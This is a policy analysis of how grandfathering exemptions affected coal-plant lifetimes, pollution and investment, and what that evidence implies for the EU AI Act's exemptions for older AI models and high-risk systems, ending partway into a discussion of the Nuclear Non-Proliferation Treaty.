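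The researchers gathered records on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, during which time 542 boilers retired. No complete list of exempt boilers existed, so they worked out each boiler's status mainly from when it entered service, and contacted state agencies and some plants when construction dates were unclear. They also compiled the states' own sulphur rules since 1970. They left out four states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, two of the country's biggest coal users, because they couldn't reliably match the rules there to individual plants.

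The comparison covered operating hours, emission rates and retirements. The researchers adjusted for each boiler's age, size, location and type of owner, and for the sulphur in its coal. They also adjusted for other pollution rules, the price of pollution permits, growth in electricity demand and competition from natural gas. A boiler that started out exempt stayed in the exempt group even if a modification later ended its exemption. Otherwise, the group would have lost the boilers most worth upgrading.

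On average, an exempt boiler ran for 787 more hours a year, or about 33 days, than an otherwise similar boiler under NSR. For each hour it ran, it emitted 2.05 more pounds of sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity, or about 500 more pounds an hour for a 250-megawatt boiler. Its chance of surviving another year was 1.5 percentage points higher, which is a large effect because fewer than 2% of boilers retired in an average year.

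The exemption made less difference in states with strict sulphur limits of their own, and after about 2010, when gas became cheap. From then on, exempt boilers no longer ran for significantly more hours.

The final version, by Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, appeared in an economics journal with noticeably different numbers.

| Estimated effect of the exemption | 2022 draft | 2025 version |
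|---|---|---|
| Fall in a boiler's yearly chance of retiring | 1.5 percentage points (84%) | 2.4 percentage points (60%) |
| Extra operating hours a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Yearly damage from extra sulphur dioxide | Up to $65 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |

The 2025 figures imply that an exempt boiler had about a 1.6% chance of retiring each year, compared with 4% without the exemption. If those rates held for ten years, 85% of boilers would survive with the exemption and 66% without it.

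### Whether the comparison is fair

Exempt boilers differ from the others in more than their legal status. The table shows averages from the 2022 draft.

| | Exempt boilers | Boilers under NSR |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,030 | 192 |
| Year entered service | 1963 | 1993 |
| Age when observed | 37 years | 12 years |
| Capacity | 251 megawatts | 497 megawatts |
| Hours run a year | 6,072 | 7,104 |
| Share that retired | 51% | 14% |

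In the raw data, exempt boilers ran for fewer hours and were more likely to retire, the opposite of the headline result. The exemption appears to keep boilers running only once the researchers account for how old and small the exempt ones were. That adjustment is hard because nearly all the old boilers were exempt and most of the young ones were not, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how boilers age.

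Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining error probably makes the effect look too small, because boiler technology improved over time and newer boilers should have lasted longer anyway. This is reasonable as far as efficiency goes, but the data start in 1985, so a boiler from 1945 appears only if it had already lasted 40 years. Such survivors may have been unusually sturdy or well placed, which could make the effect look too large.

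Scrubbers also complicate the comparison because they use corrosive chemicals that can significantly shorten a boiler's life. Part of the gap may therefore come from NSR making new boilers wear out sooner. That part still counts as an effect of the exemption if the alternative is a uniform rule, which would put scrubbers on old boilers as well, but not if the alternative is no rule.

The researchers ran a fairer test on boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, which were closer in age and technology. In its simplest version, the exemption made no significant difference to operating hours. With more adjustments, an effect reappeared, but for the smallest and least regulated boilers it was less than half as large as in the full data. The direct effect on emission rates was no longer significant. Too few of these boilers had retired to test survival, so the main finding about lifetimes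 could not be checked on the group that would give the most convincing comparison.

### Other studies of plant lifetimes

Other researchers used different methods, and those who studied power plants mostly reached the same conclusion. Heutel (2011) built a model of how owners decide when to invest in, run and scrap boilers. Bialek and colleagues report that he found the exemption from the 1970 standards, which came before NSR, increased both boilers' survival and their emissions. Such a model can estimate what owners would have done under a law that never existed, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model describes their decisions.

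Coysh et al. (2020) compared countries and found that power plants retire at significantly older ages where the rules differ more between old and new plants. Countries vary in many other ways, including fuel prices and demand growth, but the result makes it less likely that the American pattern comes from something peculiar to US law.

The best-known early studies provide less direct evidence. Stavins reports that Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that environmental regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Maloney and Brady (1988) also concluded that regulation delayed retirements. But both studies measured how strictly different places regulated air pollution, for example by how much a state's air-quality agency spent, and did not compare exempt plants with plants that had to comply. Their results fit the theory that exemptions cause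 new source bias, but they reflect the effect of the whole system of rules, including the exemptions.

Bushnell and Wolfram made a similar comparison for retirements between 1981 and 2002. Generating units in counties that failed the national ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. This is puzzling because new plants face tougher rules in those counties, which should have led owners to keep old ones longer. Local officials may have pressed owners to close old plants, or owners may have sold the right to emit to another business.

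Bushnell and Wolfram found the expected pattern only when they looked at the rest of the state. When many nearby counties also failed the standard, owners had fewer places to build a cheap replacement, and old units in the failing counties were less likely to close. For a coal unit in a state where every other county failed, this effect offset the higher retirement rate. They called the evidence "intriguing, but not conclusive".

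They also explain why the exemption should matter in an industry where officials set prices. If regulators had immediately let utilities charge customers for every cost of a new plant, the utilities would have had little reason to keep old ones running. But prices often stayed fixed between reviews, so a utility could keep what it saved by running a cheap old plant. Regulators also allegedly set the return on new investment too low, especially in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which made utilities reluctant to build anything expensive.

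Evidence from factories is mixed. Stavins reports that Becker and Henderson (2000) found grandfathering raised the survival rate of plants making organic industrial chemicals and kept otherwise unprofitable ones in business. Levinson (1999) found no significant effect on the age of commercial printing and paint factories. Bialek and colleagues describe his study as a test of NSR, although its title refers to state rules on toxic air pollutants. List, Millimet and McHone (2004) found little effect on factory closures in New York State.

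These null results are consistent with the findings for coal plants, because few factories need controls as expensive as a scrubber. The exemption therefore probably extended the lives of coal boilers, though by an uncertain amount. There is much less reason to expect the same effect in industries with cheaper controls.

### Whether exemptions deter new plants

Becker and Henderson studied several industries from 1963 to 1992 and found that NSR significantly reduced the number of new plants. In the power industry, Maloney and Brady found less investment in new plants where air-quality rules were stricter. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue concluded that tighter regulation led companies to delay construction. All three results appear in the review by Stavins.

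None of these studies isolates the exemption's effect, because a uniform rule would also have prevented some construction. But a uniform rule would have closed more old plants, leaving more customers for new ones. Measuring the exemption's share of the effect would require comparing two places with the same rules for new plants but different rules for old ones.

Market changes may also have reduced the number of new coal plants. From 1998, nearly all new fossil-fuel plants in the United States burned natural gas. Bushnell and Wolfram link the shift to gas deregulation, more efficient gas turbines and growing concern about the high capital cost of coal plants. Environmental rules may have contributed, because pollution controls are much cheaper for gas plants, but gas's share of new plants would probably have grown without them.

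The clearest example of a rule obstructing a cleaner newcomer involves combined heat and power, in which a business generates electricity on site and uses the waste heat. A modern gas turbine for this purpose emits little nitrogen oxide, yet NSR required its owner to add further controls, which Swift (2000) put at more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed. Existing sources could have made the same cuts for between one twenty-fifth and one seventy-fifth of that. Stavins cautions that the obstacle may be the kind of technology NSR demanded rather than its leniency toward old sources. Requiring every old boiler to fit controls would not have reduced the cost of the turbine's unnecessary ones.

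The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also exempted existing products, leaving about 62,000 chemicals on the American market without requiring anyone to show that they were safe. Companies had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and the agency could restrict it. The EPA could restrict old chemicals too, but it had to meet a demanding legal test, and in 1991 a court overturned most of its ban on asbestos. Congress strengthened the law in 2016 and required the agency to review existing chemicals, starting with those of highest priority.

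A chemical formula doesn't wear out, so companies could go on making an exempt substance indefinitely while a possibly safer substitute went through review. More than 20,000 new substances joined the official list over the next four decades, so the review didn't stop innovation. But that total doesn't show how many safer substitutes companies abandoned, or whether they would have developed more if old chemicals had faced the same review.

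### Plants are not firms

Most of these studies count plants, and a new plant often belongs to an established company. NSR imposed the same costs on a new boiler whether an incumbent utility or a newcomer built it. A fall in construction could therefore leave the same companies with the same market shares, running older equipment. Researchers would have to track ownership, prices and profits to find out whether the exemption increased incumbents' market power.

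The power industry is a poor place to look for that effect because, for most of the twentieth century, regulators set utilities' prices and many utilities had no direct competitor in their area. An exemption could save a utility money without taking customers from a rival.

A newcomer can also buy an exempt plant. Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) compared foreign investors who took over existing businesses with those who built new facilities. Bialek and colleagues summarise the investors' choices as consistent with substantial grandfathering in environmental rules. If investors buy old plants to avoid the rules for new ones, an exemption discourages new equipment more than it discourages new owners. The incumbent may still gain by charging the buyer for the exemption's value.

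### Whether owners avoid upgrades

In 2000, the utility Detroit Edison wanted to replace the failing blades in two steam turbines with a design that used less fuel and broke down less often. An EPA official ruled that the replacement would be a major modification. To comply, the company agreed to limit the plant's output to its earlier level, giving up part of the benefit.

Duke Energy's experience suggests the opposite. By the late 1980s, some of its exempt plants were so worn that they were often or always out of service. The company would normally have scrapped them, according to court documents that Bialek and colleagues cite. Instead, it rebuilt parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit. A modification trigger discourages such spending only if owners expect regulators to enforce it.

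The 1999 lawsuits made enforcement a serious threat, which let Bushnell and Wolfram test how plants responded. They used data on nearly 900 coal units at more than 300 plants to see how spending and fuel use changed between 1998 and 2002, when the threat was greatest. Plants without scrubbers risked a large bill if regulators decided that the owner had modified them. Plants with scrubbers had already paid most of that bill, so they served as the comparison group.

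In one version of the analysis, the plants at risk cut their capital spending by 6.1% relative to the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant in the others. Neither spending on operations and maintenance nor fuel efficiency changed consistently. The data were precise enough to rule out an efficiency loss of 1% or more.

Their 2012 article, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, similarly found some evidence of lower capital spending but no discernible effect on operating costs, fuel efficiency or emissions. This casts doubt on the utilities' claim to the government that strict enforcement was the greatest barrier to making old plants more efficient. However, four or five years may be too short for neglect to show, and some owners may have caught up after the Bush administration signalled in 2002 that it would relax enforcement.

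Two other studies suggest that the trigger changes behaviour. List, Millimet and McHone found that New York factories were less likely to be modified in areas where NSR imposed higher costs. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009) found that power plants reduced their emissions when they were likely to be sued. So a trigger can discourage some investment and also lead owners to pollute less while they fear losing the exemption. The trigger has deterred upgrades in individual cases, but researchers have not found a measurable loss in how well power plants run.

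### What happened to total pollution

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation had raised the age of power plants, but they mostly found no significant effect of that age on emissions. Stavins suggests that older plants may not have been much dirtier in that period because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants stopped improving in the 1970s. Maloney and Brady, however, concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had harmed the environment.

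The gap widened once new boilers had scrubbers. Stanton (1993) confirmed that utilities also used exempt plants more than those covered by the new-source rules.

Bialek and colleagues estimated the combined effect of longer lives, longer hours and higher emission rates. They assumed that without the exemption the country would need the same amount of coal power, and that boilers under NSR would supply whatever the old ones no longer did. For about 500 exempt boilers owned by private utilities and by commercial and industrial users, they calculated that 1998 emissions would have been 1.6 million tons lower than the actual 5.2 million.

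That is a 31% cut, but the draft also gives a figure of "up to 70%". It doesn't give a year for that figure, and in the draft 1998 is only the year with the largest saving in tons. The 70% probably belongs to a later year. The estimated saving fell to about 0.5 million tons by 2017, but the boilers' actual emissions were falling too. If those emissions had dropped to about 0.7 million tons, the saving would be roughly 70% of them.

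The damage estimates changed far more between versions than the effects on boilers did. The researchers estimated damages of $65 billion for 1998, in 2000 dollars, by multiplying the extra tons in each county by an estimate of the harm from one more ton in 2011. This works out to about $40,000 a ton. They warned that this method tends to exaggerate the total.

Bialek-Gregory and colleagues later put the yearly damage at no more than $2.5 billion, one twenty-sixth of the earlier figure, in a calculation they call conservative. The estimated effects on retirement and operating hours had grown by then, so they can't explain the fall. A change in the years covered probably doesn't explain all of it either, because the draft put the damage at more than $10 billion even in 2017. The fall must come largely from changes in the estimates of emissions or of the harm each ton causes. The $2.5 billion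 figure is the better guide, but such a large revision leaves the true damage very uncertain.

Higher emissions from other plants might also have offset part of the estimated saving. A national cap on sulphur dioxide covered the dirtiest coal units from 1995 and nearly all large ones from 2000. If exempt boilers had emitted less, their owners could have sold the spare permits to other plants, which could then have emitted more. The draft's calculation does not include this response. It also leaves out pollutants other than sulphur dioxide and the possibility that higher costs would have reduced coal use, and these omissions could make the estimate too low.

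The exemption therefore very likely led to more pollution from old plants than a uniform rule would have, and probably more total pollution in the years before the cap. The most specific evidence on whether pollution also rose above what it would have been with no new rule comes from cars.

When the United States tightened its emission limits for new cars in 1981, it exempted existing cars. Gruenspecht estimated in 1982 that the added cost would reduce new-car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years, as some drivers kept their old cars longer. For about four years, carbon monoxide emissions would be around 1% higher than without the new limits, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would be lower throughout. After six years, emissions of all three would be lower than without the new limits, and by 1990 the reductions would reach 4.5% for carbon monoxide and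 15% for hydrocarbons.

A study from 1982 could only project emissions in 1990, though Stavins presents these numbers as findings. Gruenspecht estimated from real data how car buyers and owners respond to prices, then used those estimates to calculate what the new limits would do. The results make a temporary increase in emissions plausible but don't show that one occurred.

In a 2001 study, Gruenspecht examined California's plan to make manufacturers sell some zero-emission cars. Manufacturers would have raised prices on their other models to cover the cost, reducing new-car sales by 2% to 3%. He calculated that the extra pollution from older cars staying on the road would more than cancel out the benefit of the clean ones. The requirement would have made the average new car only slightly cleaner, so even a small delay in scrapping old cars was enough to outweigh that benefit.

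## Does the evidence carry over to AI models and safety spending?

The evidence from power plants applies poorly to frontier AI models, because developers usually replace their models within two or three years. It applies better to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. An employer may keep these much longer, and the EU exempts existing ones on terms like those for old coal plants.

Stavins lists five factors that probably determine how much damage an exemption does: how long old units last, how fast new ones improve, whether old ones get worse with age, how the market works and what form the rule takes. He offers them as subjects for further research, not as proven tests.

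### How long frontier models stay on sale

Developers announce when they will stop offering a model through their API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a similar schedule from OpenAI, and the Google notices in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Most release dates come from the models' names and may be off by a few days. The release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Google Cloud.

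| Model | Released | Leaves the developer's API | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
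| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

AI models' lives seem to be getting shorter, and some last only weeks. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and from 15 December it will send requests for that model to a different one. By contrast, Stavins notes that the average life of cars nearly doubled in 25 years, which may have made exemptions for old cars more harmful.

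Anthropic has retired every model it released before August 2025 on the platforms it runs, although Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. In early December 2026, OpenAI still offered o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google still offered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model in the same family as 2.5 Pro. In mid-2026, Microsoft's cloud service listed xAI's Grok 4 with no retirement date.

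The EU's two-year grace period for older general-purpose models runs until 2 August 2027, more than six months after OpenAI removes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API. For models withdrawn before the deadline, the grace period has the same effect as a permanent exemption. OpenAI may never have to publish a summary of GPT-4o's training data, for example, unless it keeps supplying the model to customers who pay for dedicated capacity, an option it sometimes offers after a shutdown.

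AI models' short lives limit how long an exemption can delay their replacement. In the machine-replacement model, an exemption made a ten-year machine last a fifth longer, or two more years. For an AI model with a one-year life, a fifth longer would be 2.4 months. If keeping either one in use does the same extra harm per year, the machine's delay does ten times as much extra harm as the AI model's.

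Even 2.4 months probably overstates how much longer a frontier model would stay in use. In the economic model of replacement, a unit's life grows with the square root of its price. The machine lasted a fifth longer because the rule raised the price of a new one by 44%. If an AI model costs $1 billion to train and compliance adds $10 million, the price rises by 1%, and a one-year life would lengthen by less than two days.

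AI models don't wear out as machines do, but keeping them available still costs money. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of maintaining public access. Anthropic also needs the computing capacity for new models, and as those improve, it gives up more revenue by running an old one, much as rising upkeep makes an old machine less profitable.

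Customers can also delay a model's retirement. OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it because some subscribers wanted more time and preferred the old model. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, about six months later. That delay was longer than the 2.4 months in the example, and OpenAI attributed it to users' wishes rather than regulation.

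### Whether old models are worse

Exemptions for old power plants did harm partly because new plants were much cleaner. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their newer models as "safer and more capable", but a more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

Suppose an old model helps with 10% of harmful requests and causes 1 unit of harm each time, while a new model helps with only 1% but causes 50 units each time. Out of a hundred harmful requests, the old model causes 10 units of harm and the new one causes 50, so keeping the old model in use reduces harm. If the new model caused only 5 units each time it helped, its total would be 5, and delaying the switch would increase harm. The most dangerous models may therefore be the newest, which an exemption for old models doesn't cover.

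A new hiring tool is more likely to improve on an old one. If the EU's rules on data quality and testing work, a compliant tool should discriminate less than an exempt one. Ranking applicants more accurately also doesn't create an obvious new danger.

A model can also become less safe with age, even though its file stays the same, because people may find and share new ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's "legacy" models no longer receive updates, which could make this worse, although a developer can still improve the filters around a model without retraining it. Even without attacks, a hiring tool can become less accurate as jobs and qualifications change.

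A frontier developer that kept an old model as its main product to avoid compliance costs would soon lose customers to better models. Employers may find it harder to switch hiring tools, because they have to move applicants' records and retrain staff, so a vendor can keep them as customers for longer with an ageing product.

Whether the evidence carries over also depends on the form of the rule. New Source Review required expensive equipment on each new boiler, while most duties on frontier developers involve plans, tests and reports. The EU's exemption for high-risk AI systems is more like the American exemption for coal plants, because both can last until the owner makes a major change.

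| Condition | Coal boilers | Frontier models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long they last | Decades | Usually one to two and a half years | Possibly many years |
| Are new ones safer? | Much cleaner with scrubbers | Unclear, because they can also do more harm | Probably, if the rules work |
| Do old ones get worse? | Parts wear out | People may find ways around safeguards | Accuracy may fall as jobs change |
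| Market | Officials set prices for much of the period | Strong pressure to release better models | Customers may find switching costly |
| Form of exemption | Permanent until a major modification | EU grace period until August 2027 | Permanent until a significant redesign, for private customers |

### Where short lives offer no reassurance

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Developers cannot recall those copies. In the mid-2026 list, Microsoft gave no retirement date for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. Even if Microsoft stopped offering it, others could keep running it as long as they had suitable computers.

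The exemption may add little to this problem, because a uniform rule couldn't recall the copies either. It makes more difference to duties that someone can still carry out, such as a developer documenting the training data or a cloud company adding safeguards to the copy it hosts.

Organisations may also keep using a model after its developer stops offering it. As of May 2026, Microsoft's schedule for its US government cloud keeps GPT-4.1 available until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI removes it from its own API. But the same schedule removes GPT-4o earlier than OpenAI does.

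A high-risk system can outlast the model it runs on. If an employer would normally keep a hiring tool for ten years, keeping it a fifth longer would again add two years. But a vendor that uses a model run by OpenAI or Google may have to replace that model several times in that period, and any replacement could end the exemption. A vendor that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can leave the tool unchanged. The EU's exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to choose models that nobody can withdraw.

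Exemptions for companies and data centres could last much longer than exemptions for models. A data-centre building can stay in use for decades, and an exempt company that replaced its main model every year could train ten generations of models under the old terms in a decade.

An exemption for an unusually large model could also give its owner an advantage that outlasts the model. Developers can use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", a process called distillation. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. Suppose lawmakers counted compute the same way and capped new training at 10^26 FLOP, but let an incumbent keep a model trained with 10^27. The incumbent could use that model to train new students under the cap. A newcomer would have no teacher of that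 size unless the incumbent let it train students with the exempt model.

### What counts as a changed model

Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose model by training it further on a smaller set of data. A retailer might do this to build a customer-service chatbot. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written a month before the August 2025 cut-off date, estimated that the EU probably had thousands of modified models. It was unclear whether a modified version released after that date would share the original model's grace period.

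The law firm argued that every modified version of an exempt model should also be exempt. A business can't properly explain how it changed a model's architecture if the original developer hasn't had to document that architecture. Denying the exemption to modified versions would also have exposed small businesses to lawsuits over them while the original developer stayed protected.

The Commission's guidelines, published later that month, treat further work by the original developer as part of the same model if it builds on the same initial training run. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A retailer that fine-tuned it with 10^21 FLOP would use only one thirty-thousandth of the original compute. A company that crossed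 the threshold after August 2025 would presumably get no grace period, because it would be releasing a new model.

Compute is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that developers can make models more capable without a larger initial training run, such as by letting them "reason" for longer before they answer. A company could therefore make a model much better at finding software flaws while using far less than a third of the original compute. Some researchers thought at the time that larger training runs were producing smaller gains, but Caputo's point about thresholds holds even if they were wrong.

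An exempt high-risk system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. But an exempt system may never have had that assessment, so there may be no official record of what its provider foresaw.

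In *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte considers the two tests similar but not identical, because the exemption depends on the original design. It thinks changes to a system's operating software or architecture might end the exemption, and it advises companies to review even minor changes. It also recommends recording the training methods, types of data and decision thresholds before the cut-off date, so that companies can show which design is exempt. Vendors that follow this advice will do some of the paperwork the exemption was meant to spare them.

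Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. Slaughter and May reported in September 2026 that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still in draft and that the technical standards had not appeared. The law firm also found little guidance on where one AI system ends and another begins. If a hiring tool includes the employer's personnel database, for example, an upgrade to the database might count as a change to the tool.

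Customers also have reason to be cautious about changing a system, because under the Act an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take over the provider's duties. Slaughter and May notes that many of these duties depend on knowledge or control of the system that a customer may not have.

### A patch, an upgrade and a new model

Suppose an exempt hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The vendor could correct the tool's scores afterward or retrain the part that ranks candidates. A simple correction probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, but retraining might. A frontier developer doesn't face this problem when it applies a safety patch to its own general-purpose model, because the patched version is still the same model.

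Suppose the vendor's tool ranks written applications, and the vendor adds a feature that analyses video interviews. The tool would take in a new kind of data and judge applicants in a new way, so the vendor would probably lose the exemption. A frontier developer could improve an older general-purpose model just as much and keep the EU grace period, provided it built on the same initial training run. In California, the same improvement could require a new transparency report if it counted as a substantial modification.

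Third, the vendor could replace the language model inside its tool. The new model might read and rank applications differently, which would give regulators a strong argument that the design had changed. The vendor could reply that it had replaced only one component of the design.

The model behind a vendor's product sometimes changes without any action by the vendor. Since 1 December 2026, software that requests Gemini 2.5 Pro has received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model. If this happened to an exempt hiring tool after the cut-off date, the vendor might lose its exemption because of Google's decision. The European Union's amending regulation doesn't specify whose design changes end the exemption.

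| Change | Older general-purpose model in the EU | Exempt high-risk system in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Keeps its grace period if the original developer makes the patch | Probably stays exempt after a small correction; unclear after retraining |
| Capability upgrade | Keeps its grace period if the original developer builds on the same training run | Probably loses its exemption if the upgrade adds a new function |
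| New underlying model | A new initial training run creates a new model with no grace period | May lose its exemption, even if another company made the switch |

### Whether owners would avoid useful changes

Stavins warns that power plant owners may put off maintenance that could end an exemption, which makes the plants less reliable. An uncertain rule can cause such delays even if regulators would probably allow the work.

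Suppose full compliance would cost a vendor €1 million, and a patch that reduces bias would save it €50,000 in complaints and lost customers. If the vendor sees a 10% chance that the patch will end its exemption, the patch's expected cost is €100,000, and the vendor has reason to skip it. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is €20,000, and the patch is worth making. The vendor's calculation leaves out the harm to rejected applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

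Researchers found no measurable loss in how well American coal plants ran, but hiring-tool vendors may respond more strongly because software companies normally change their products far more often than power companies rebuild boilers. A vendor that avoided every uncertain change for five years might skip dozens of updates. Competition would limit this if customers noticed the tool getting worse.

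Frontier developers have much less reason to delay improvements or new models. They can patch and improve their older models during the grace period, which ends in August 2027 whatever they do. They also need new models to keep up with competitors.

Vendors of high-risk systems could bring redesigns forward to qualify for the exemption. A vendor that plans a redesign for 2028 has reason to finish it before the cut-off date. Customers might get useful improvements sooner, but the vendor might also release the design before testing it properly.

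### What exemptions do to safety spending

An exemption for old models affects safety spending less when the company also sells new ones. Much of a safety programme, including security staff, incident reporting and risk management plans, serves the whole company. Other work, such as testing a model and documenting its training data, applies to one model at a time.

Suppose the company-wide programme costs $10 million a year and the work on each model costs $1 million.

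| Company | Cost under a uniform rule | Cost if old models are exempt | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new models and two old ones | $16 million | $14 million | 13% |
| One new model and one old one | $12 million | $11 million | 8% |
| One old model and no new ones | $11 million | $0 | 100% |

The first company must run the programme for its new models anyway, so exempting the old ones saves it little. It may choose to protect its old models too, because extending an existing monitoring system to them could cost little. The third company has no legal reason to run a programme. Frontier developers usually resemble the first company, while a small vendor of high-risk systems can easily resemble the third.

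Based on forecasts by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a vendor that sold only one exempt hiring tool for ten years would avoid spending between €0.9 million and just over €1 million on a quality management system.

The exemption also makes the vendor's next product more expensive to launch than it would be under a uniform rule, which would already have required the vendor to set up a quality management system. An exempt vendor would have to pay for that system when it launched a second tool. It might therefore keep selling the old tool and put off the new one, as a power company might put off building a new plant.

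There is a reasonable safety argument for some relief. If a developer has only ten people who can test for dangerous capabilities, and new models are more dangerous, exempting weak old models could free those people to test stronger new ones. But age alone doesn't justify an exemption, since some old models may still be dangerous.

A legal duty can also change products it doesn't cover. Slaughter and May reports that Anthropic added watermarks to its models' text worldwide and linked the decision to the AI Act. The law firm suggests this may have been partly to save computing capacity, because running separate versions for different regions can take a lot of it. Developers might likewise extend some safeguards to exempt models if running one system for every model takes less capacity than running two. That is less likely for safeguards that require retraining each model.

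### What release dates show

The August 2025 cut-off provides a small test of whether frontier developers rush to qualify for an exemption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Both missed the cut-off by less than a week. If the companies had released these models on 1 August, the grace period would have lasted until August 2027, after Opus 4.1's retirement and GPT-5's shutdown date.

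The companies may not have been ready to release the models earlier, and the reward for doing so was small. The Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026, three days before Anthropic retired Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 might also have kept an earlier model's grace period if Anthropic built both models from the same initial training run. Even so, two leading developers passed up a chance to keep important models outside the rules for as long as they were on sale, which suggests that qualifying for the grace period was not a high priority.

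The retirement notices also don't suggest that developers kept old models on sale to use the exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI have withdrawn or scheduled the withdrawal of many models well before the grace period ends. But the notices give no figures for safety spending. To measure the exemption's effect on that spending, researchers would need to compare what developers spent on testing and protecting older models, before and after the rules began, with spending on similar models that had to comply.

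## Do unequal terms make later entrants stay out?

Unequal terms can make a state refuse a treaty it would otherwise join, but there are few clear historical cases. Most states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty put at a disadvantage joined it anyway, and those that stayed out usually had security reasons too. A state that is behind in AI would probably care as much about how dangerous the race is and what it could gain by continuing alone as about what the leaders get to keep.

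### When a lagging state would refuse

Suppose two states are competing to build advanced AI and one is behind. Without a treaty, there is a 20% risk of a disaster, which the lagging state values at 0. If there is no disaster, the lagging state has a 25% chance of coming out ahead, which it values at 2, and a 75% chance of ending up behind, which it values at 0.5. Staying out of the treaty is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 0.7, to the lagging state.

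A treaty that removed the risk on equal terms would be worth 1 to the state, so it would join. If the treaty froze its disadvantage and was worth only 0.6, the state would refuse. Other states would then have to offer at least 0.1 more, in money, technology or military protection, to bring it in.

The leader has to agree as well. It has a 75% chance of the outcome worth 2, so staying out is worth 1.3, and equal terms wouldn't attract it. If a treaty that froze its lead were worth 1.4, the leader would sign, but giving the lagging state 0.1 would use up its whole gain. The table shows how the bargain changes if both states think the race is more dangerous.

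| Risk of disaster | Value of staying out, lagging state | Value of staying out, leader | Equal terms (1 each) | Frozen positions (0.6 and 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 1.30 | Leader refuses | Lagging state refuses |
| 30% | 0.61 | 1.14 | Leader refuses | Lagging state refuses, narrowly |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.98 | Both join | Both join |

At 30%, the leader could give the lagging state 0.1 out of the frozen deal, and both would be better off than racing. At 40%, no transfer is needed. The terms therefore matter most when states fear the race enough to negotiate but not enough to accept whatever they are offered.

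Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on building treaty verification into AI chips, use a similar model but expect the leader to be the reluctant party. They set the value of cooperation at 1. The value of racing is the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster and by the state's chance of winning. With the numbers above, racing would be worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4, to the lagging state, which would accept even the frozen deal. Racing would be worth 1.2 to the leader, which would refuse equal terms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could then offer the leader concessions. Letting the leader keep its existing models could be one.

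Their result differs because they value losing the race at 0, the same as a disaster. They acknowledge this is probably unrealistic, since a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, the lagging state again has a reason to hold out.

A state might also stay out while the others sign, a case neither calculation covers. Suppose the signatories' restraint cuts the risk of disaster to 5% and raises the outsider's chance of coming out ahead to 40%. Staying out is then worth 0.95 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.05, so the state would refuse even equal terms. It might still publicly blame unfair terms. A holdout's complaint about unequal terms is therefore weak evidence that equal terms would have persuaded it to join.

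### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Five states could join as nuclear powers because they had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons, and testing one after the cut-off does not qualify a state for the exemption. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline, and the treaty called for cooperation on civilian nuclear technology.

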